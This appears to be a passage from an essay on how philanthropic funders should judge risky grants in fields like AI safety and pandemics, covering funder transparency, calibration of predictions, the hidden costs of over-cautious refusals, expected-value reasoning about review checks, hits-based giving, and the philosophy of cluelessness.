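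Most grantmakers reveal less than that. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three people interested in grantmaking discuss why funders keep their reasoning in private documents, and one of them blames fear of hostile journalists. That is only their impression, though the political attacks on AI safety donors make it plausible. The Long-Term Future Fund has been more open. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported on 327 grants worth $12.16 million that it paid between January 2022 and April 2023. Still, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. Some may have had good reasons, such as privacy, but outsiders can't review unreported grants.

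Open Philanthropy's staff often write down predictions when they recommend a grant, for instance that the grantee will hire a certain number of people within a year. In 2022, Javier Prieto published the organization's analysis of 743 predictions whose outcomes were known. The staff scored about 0.22 on a scale where 0 is perfect foresight, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Events they called likely tended to happen more often than those they called unlikely. However, the staff usually judged the outcomes of their own predictions, which may have made the results look better, and a correct prediction about hiring doesn't show whether the new employees did harm.

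The same habit could help funders assess the risk of harm. Before paying the institute, each reviewer could estimate the chance that a major newspaper prints the name of the technique, that a government restricts it within two years, or that vaccine researchers publicly denounce the report. These are imperfect signs of harm or benefit, but the funder can check them later, and after 50 such grants it would know which reviewers' estimates to trust.

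An independent review can go further if the funder is willing to publish it. From 2009, the Gates Foundation and its partners spent about $575 million on a programme to improve teaching in several American school districts and charter school networks, mainly by changing how they evaluated, trained and rewarded teachers. The foundation hired RAND to evaluate it. In 2018, RAND reported that the programme hadn't achieved its goals for students, and that results in the participating districts were no better overall than in similar ones. RAND could say this with some confidence because it could compare similar districts and because the foundation had commissioned the evaluation long before the results were known.

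MacArthur also used outside evaluators before it left the nuclear field. Reviewers of work on catastrophic risks will rarely find a good comparison, and the institute's report has none. They can at least interview people who had no part in it, including the vaccine researchers, the officials who received it and the virologist who objected. They should also look at rejected applications. If another donor paid for a report that the funder had refused as too dangerous, what happened to that report is some of the best evidence the funder will get about its own judgement.

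## When is a cautious refusal the more harmful choice?

A funder that declines to fund a dangerous report can sometimes find out what happened when another donor paid for it. But if it rejects a good project and nobody else pays, it has almost no evidence of what was lost, because the researchers take other jobs and the people the project would have helped never hear of it.

Funders rarely suffer for refusing a grant they should have made, because journalists are less likely to write about it than about a grant that went wrong. Even a grantmaker who cares only about doing good will hear more complaints about bad grants than about missed ones, and may learn to refuse too often.

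### Losses nobody sees

Researchers can sometimes estimate the harm caused by caution. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government closed nearly half of the country's nuclear reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. In 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the policy caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal-fired power stations ran more and polluted the air. By their estimate, the policy's costs far exceeded even the highest estimates of what Germany saved by avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. A reactor accident that killed 1,100 people would have been one of the worst industrial disasters in history, but the deaths from the closures were estimated with a model, and doctors could not identify which patients would otherwise have lived.

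Wrong refusals by grantmakers are even harder to count. In the 1990s, the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for research on messenger RNA, and her university demoted her. The reviewers doubted that her research would work, not that it was safe. People know about their mistake only because she carried on and made discoveries that led to the main COVID-19 vaccines, for which she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

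Warnings about accidental harm can add to these losses. 80,000 Hours worried that its essay on the subject would discourage people from starting valuable projects, and it expected cautious people to take the advice most seriously, though they need it least. Suppose ten people are each considering a project, and five of them are careful. If a warning persuades four of the careful people to give up but none of the others, six projects remain, and careless people run five of them.

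The objection that a project might do harm is also easy to make and hard to disprove. An established institute can raise it against a new rival, and a large funder can raise it against someone who wants to investigate its grants. Some effective altruists complain that colleagues have used the unilateralist's curse to argue against competition, as if every organisation should have a monopoly. Those colleagues may be sincere, since it is easy to mistake a threat to one's own organisation for a threat to the field. A funder can ask whether the objector would still object if the established institute had proposed the same project.

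### When a check loses more than it saves

Suppose a grant has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value, meaning the average result over many such grants, is 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 10. The funder then adds a check, such as a panel of outside reviewers, that stops 60% of harmful grants and 20% of good ones. The expected benefit falls from 30 to 24, but the expected harm falls from 20 to 8, so the check raises the expected value to 16.

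| Chance of harm | Expected value without the check | Expected value with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 16 |
| 15% | 0 | 12 |
| 30% | −30 | 0 |

The check stops harmful grants three times as often as good ones, so it helps only if the expected harm is more than a third of the expected benefit. At a 5% chance of harm, the check has no net benefit, and below that it makes things worse. A check that stopped harmful and good grants equally often would reduce the expected value of any grant worth making.

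Halving the chance of harm, the size of the harm or the share of harmful grants the check catches would wipe out the gain from 10 to 16, as would doubling the benefit or the share of good grants the check stops. The chance of harm still matters most in practice, because funders know so little about it. If the chance of success were anywhere between 15% and 60%, the check would at worst break even. But the chance of harm could easily be as low as 1%, where the check loses about 5 units, or as high as 20%, where it gains 18.

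A funder's own record doesn't help much in estimating the chance that a grant will do harm. Suppose it has seen no harm from 20 similar grants. The chance of such a record would be 67% if each grant had a 2% chance of doing harm, 36% if it had a 5% chance, and 12% if it had a 10% chance. The funder would need about 60 harmless grants in a row to be 95% confident that the chance was below 5%, assuming it would notice the harm. In crime prevention, where researchers have counted harmful results, 3.4% of results were significantly harmful. At that rate this check would do slightly more harm than good, but nobody knows whether the rate for grants on AI or pandemics is similar.

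The size of the harm may be even harder to estimate. If a grant could do 20,000 in harm instead of 200, the check would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was above 0.05%. No funder will make enough grants to measure a chance that small, so it has to rely on arguments about how the harm could happen. The potential benefit might be just as large, though, and then the check would again be worthwhile only if the harm was fairly likely.

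Funders have more control over how many good grants their check stops. If reviewers could often fix a project instead of rejecting it, and this cut the share of good grants lost from 20% to 10%, the check in the example would be worth using whenever the chance of harm was above 2.5%.

### Betting on rare successes

Open Philanthropy based much of its giving on the view that a few enormous successes probably produce most of philanthropy's good. In 2016, Karnofsky called this approach hits-based giving. He said the organisation was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if success would do enough good. In his example, spending $1 million to prevent 500 deaths with certainty is no better than spending it on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

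A funder looking for hits has to give up some familiar safeguards. Karnofsky didn't require strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas with both have usually been funded already. He also wanted as few people as possible to decide on each grant, because a compromise among many people is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary. This preference conflicts with the standard remedy for the unilateralist's curse, which is to let a majority decide.

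One of Karnofsky's examples is the contraceptive pill. He cites *The Birth of the Pill*, a history by Jonathan Eig, according to which the philanthropist and feminist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research. Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for birth control, advised her. Karnofsky thinks governments and other funders neglected the research because contraception was so controversial. A foundation worried about its reputation would have been right to expect controversy and would have had good reason to refuse. But the pill became one of the most widely used methods of birth control.

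In the 1950s, researchers tested the birth control pill on women in Puerto Rico at much higher doses than doctors prescribe today, without telling them the drug was experimental. More caution about those trials would have protected the women and needn't have stopped the research. McCormick's example is a good argument for tolerating controversy, but it doesn't justify harming people who haven't agreed to the risk.

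Karnofsky admits that famous successes may be the few cases people remember among many failures. He replies that each of his donors was one of only a few prominent philanthropists interested in the issue, so he wasn't choosing from a huge number of cases. But he also says he chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. One case is the research on high-yielding crops that helped prevent famine. The Ford Foundation helped pay for that research while also supporting population control in India, so a funder can back a great success and contribute to a disaster in the same country and decades.

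Karnofsky compares hits-based giving to venture capital, where a few successful companies make up for many failures. But a grant can do far more damage than its cost, while an investor can lose only what she puts in. In his example, a grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If it instead had an 89% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths, its expected value would fall to zero.

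Making more grants raises the chance of a great success, but it also raises the chance of serious harm. Suppose each grant has a 4% chance of a great success and a 1% chance of serious harm. A donor who makes five grants has an 18% chance of at least one great success. A donor who makes 100 has a 98% chance, but also a 63% chance of doing serious harm at least once. That risk may be acceptable if the harm affects one project, but not if it sets back the whole field.

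Karnofsky tells funders to be more cautious and look harder for counterarguments when a misguided project could do a lot of damage. Yet a year later, Open Philanthropy's published case for its OpenAI grant left out the risk of speeding up AI. People excited about a possible hit aren't well placed to judge the worst case, so a funder that makes such bets should ask someone else to judge it.

### Dropping the dangerous options first

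80,000 Hours recommends a more cautious rule. Someone comparing several options should first drop any that might not just fail but set back the field or leave things much worse, then choose the most promising of the rest. It argues that the case for taking a large risk for even larger benefits depends on getting the details of an estimate right, and "your estimate is probably not right".

How much a funder loses by following this rule depends on its alternatives. It would have to reject the grant in the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of doing harm worth 200. If it also has a safe option worth 8, it gives up only 2 units by following the rule, and it comes out 18 ahead if the true chance of harm is 20%. But if it can only leave the money in the bank, it gives up the full 10. The rule therefore protects funders at little loss in a field like flu research, where they can often choose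 safer projects.

The rule of eliminating any option that might lead to disaster works less well when every option is dangerous. With mirror life, both publishing the warning and keeping quiet might have led to disaster. If "might" covers every disaster someone can imagine, the rule eliminates both. 80,000 Hours accepts that the most promising options often have the biggest downsides, and says people then have to reason more carefully. It also thinks that people who already have the training, judgement and contacts should probably take on risky projects that others should leave alone. It doesn't think that everyone without experience should have done nothing in an emergency such as COVID-19.

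A funder could make the rule easier to use by deciding in advance how likely a disaster must be before it counts. It should apply the same threshold to refusing a project as to funding it.

### What if nobody can foresee the effects?

Hits-based giving and the 80,000 Hours rule both depend on a funder being able to predict something useful about a grant's consequences. Some philosophers doubt that funders can, because an action's indirect effects may be much larger than the effects anyone can foresee.

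In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of the problem from a serious one. In the harmless version, helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child's life will probably matter more than one safe crossing. But it is equally plausible that helping her leads to a murderous dictator and that not helping her does, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value and a person can ignore them.

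Greaves calls the serious version complex cluelessness. It arises when there are real reasons to expect one choice to have better unforeseen effects than another, other reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Evaluators count the children it saves, but saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Greaves has noticed that some people give little or nothing to charity because they want to be more confident that they would do good.

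One way to describe this predicament is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the evidence supports any chance of harm between 2% and 20%, the grant in the earlier example has an expected value anywhere from 26 to −10. Greaves considers three rules for such cases. The most lenient forbids an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, so the funder may either make the grant or refuse it. The strictest forbids an option if another is better at even one probability in the range, so the funder may do neither. Under the third, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best fits the discomfort people feel.

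None of these rules favours refusing. A funder who can't tell whether a grant will do more good than harm also can't tell whether refusing it will, so cluelessness is no reason to think that doing nothing is the safe choice.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends the stronger conclusion that people understand the consequences of their actions far too coarsely, and are unaware of too many of them, to justify preferring any action to another on the ground that it is better for everyone overall. They can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays. The three judges said that none had significantly changed their minds, and they withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the outcome is only weak evidence that his argument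 is sound.

Elliott Thornley, who won first place, argued that someone with a range of probabilities can still rule out options that aren't best for any probability in the range. For instance, a funder unsure whether to publish a report on a dangerous technique might find that publishing it with the full method is never the best choice. Jesse Clifton, a judge, liked the argument but replied that an option can be best for one probability and terrible for others, so passing this test is little reason to choose it.

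Greaves may offer the best reply to her own problem of complex cluelessness, which is that people also face it when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and governments face it when they decide whether to go to war. Most people accept that they have to use their judgement, and they would find it unhealthy to be paralysed by every such choice. 80,000 Hours' *Cluelessness* makes the related point that the argument from cluelessness would undermine every appeal to consequences, including the usual reasons for supporting a government policy. A donor therefore can't use the argument selectively to reject philanthropy, although this doesn't refute it.

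Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that side effects are much harder to check for work on existential risks than for programs such as mosquito net distribution. Researchers can investigate the likely side effects of nets one at a time. GiveWell has looked at whether nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent work, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Among efforts to reduce existential risks, research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, even a small trial, could weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting by leaving the other side less able to retaliate.

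Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They think this favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the distant future. It could still support some work on catastrophic risks, since a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next 20 years would kill people alive today. But a donor who followed their advice would have more reason to pay for better hospital ventilation than for a plan to steer civilisation over the next thousand years.

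### When more caution is justified

A funder should be more careful when it can't undo the harm. Suppose that by waiting a year, it would lose a tenth of the benefit in the earlier example but discover half of the harmful projects in time to stop them. Waiting would raise the expected value from 10 to 17. If the harm were reversible, the funder could pay for the project now, learn the same things along the way and stop if necessary. But the effects of delay can be irreversible too, because a team may break up or a government may decide without the research. Waiting is worthwhile only if the funder expects to learn something and the opportunity will still be there.

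It also matters who bears the risk. McCormick risked her money, but the health risks fell on the women in Puerto Rico. An expected value adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it can hide that the people who would suffer had no say and might get none of the benefit. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and a funder can reasonably give extra weight to harm it might cause. But it can't treat such harm as absolutely forbidden. Friederich mentions an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that a rule against causing significant harm could prohibit any action, since almost everything people do has serious consequences they can't foresee.

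Finally, a funder should take objections more seriously when they come from people who can tell harmful projects from harmless ones. Suppose a virologist objects to 60% of harmful projects and 20% of all others. If she objects to the grant in the example, the estimated chance of harm rises from 10% to 25%, the estimated chance of benefit falls from 30% to 25%, and the expected value drops from 10 to −25. The funder should then refuse unless it can change the project. If a rival institute objects to 60% of harmful projects and half of all others, its objection raises the estimated chance of harm only to about 12%, and the grant is still worth making. The rival may still have noticed a real danger, so the funder should ask for its reasons and have someone with no stake in the decision check them.
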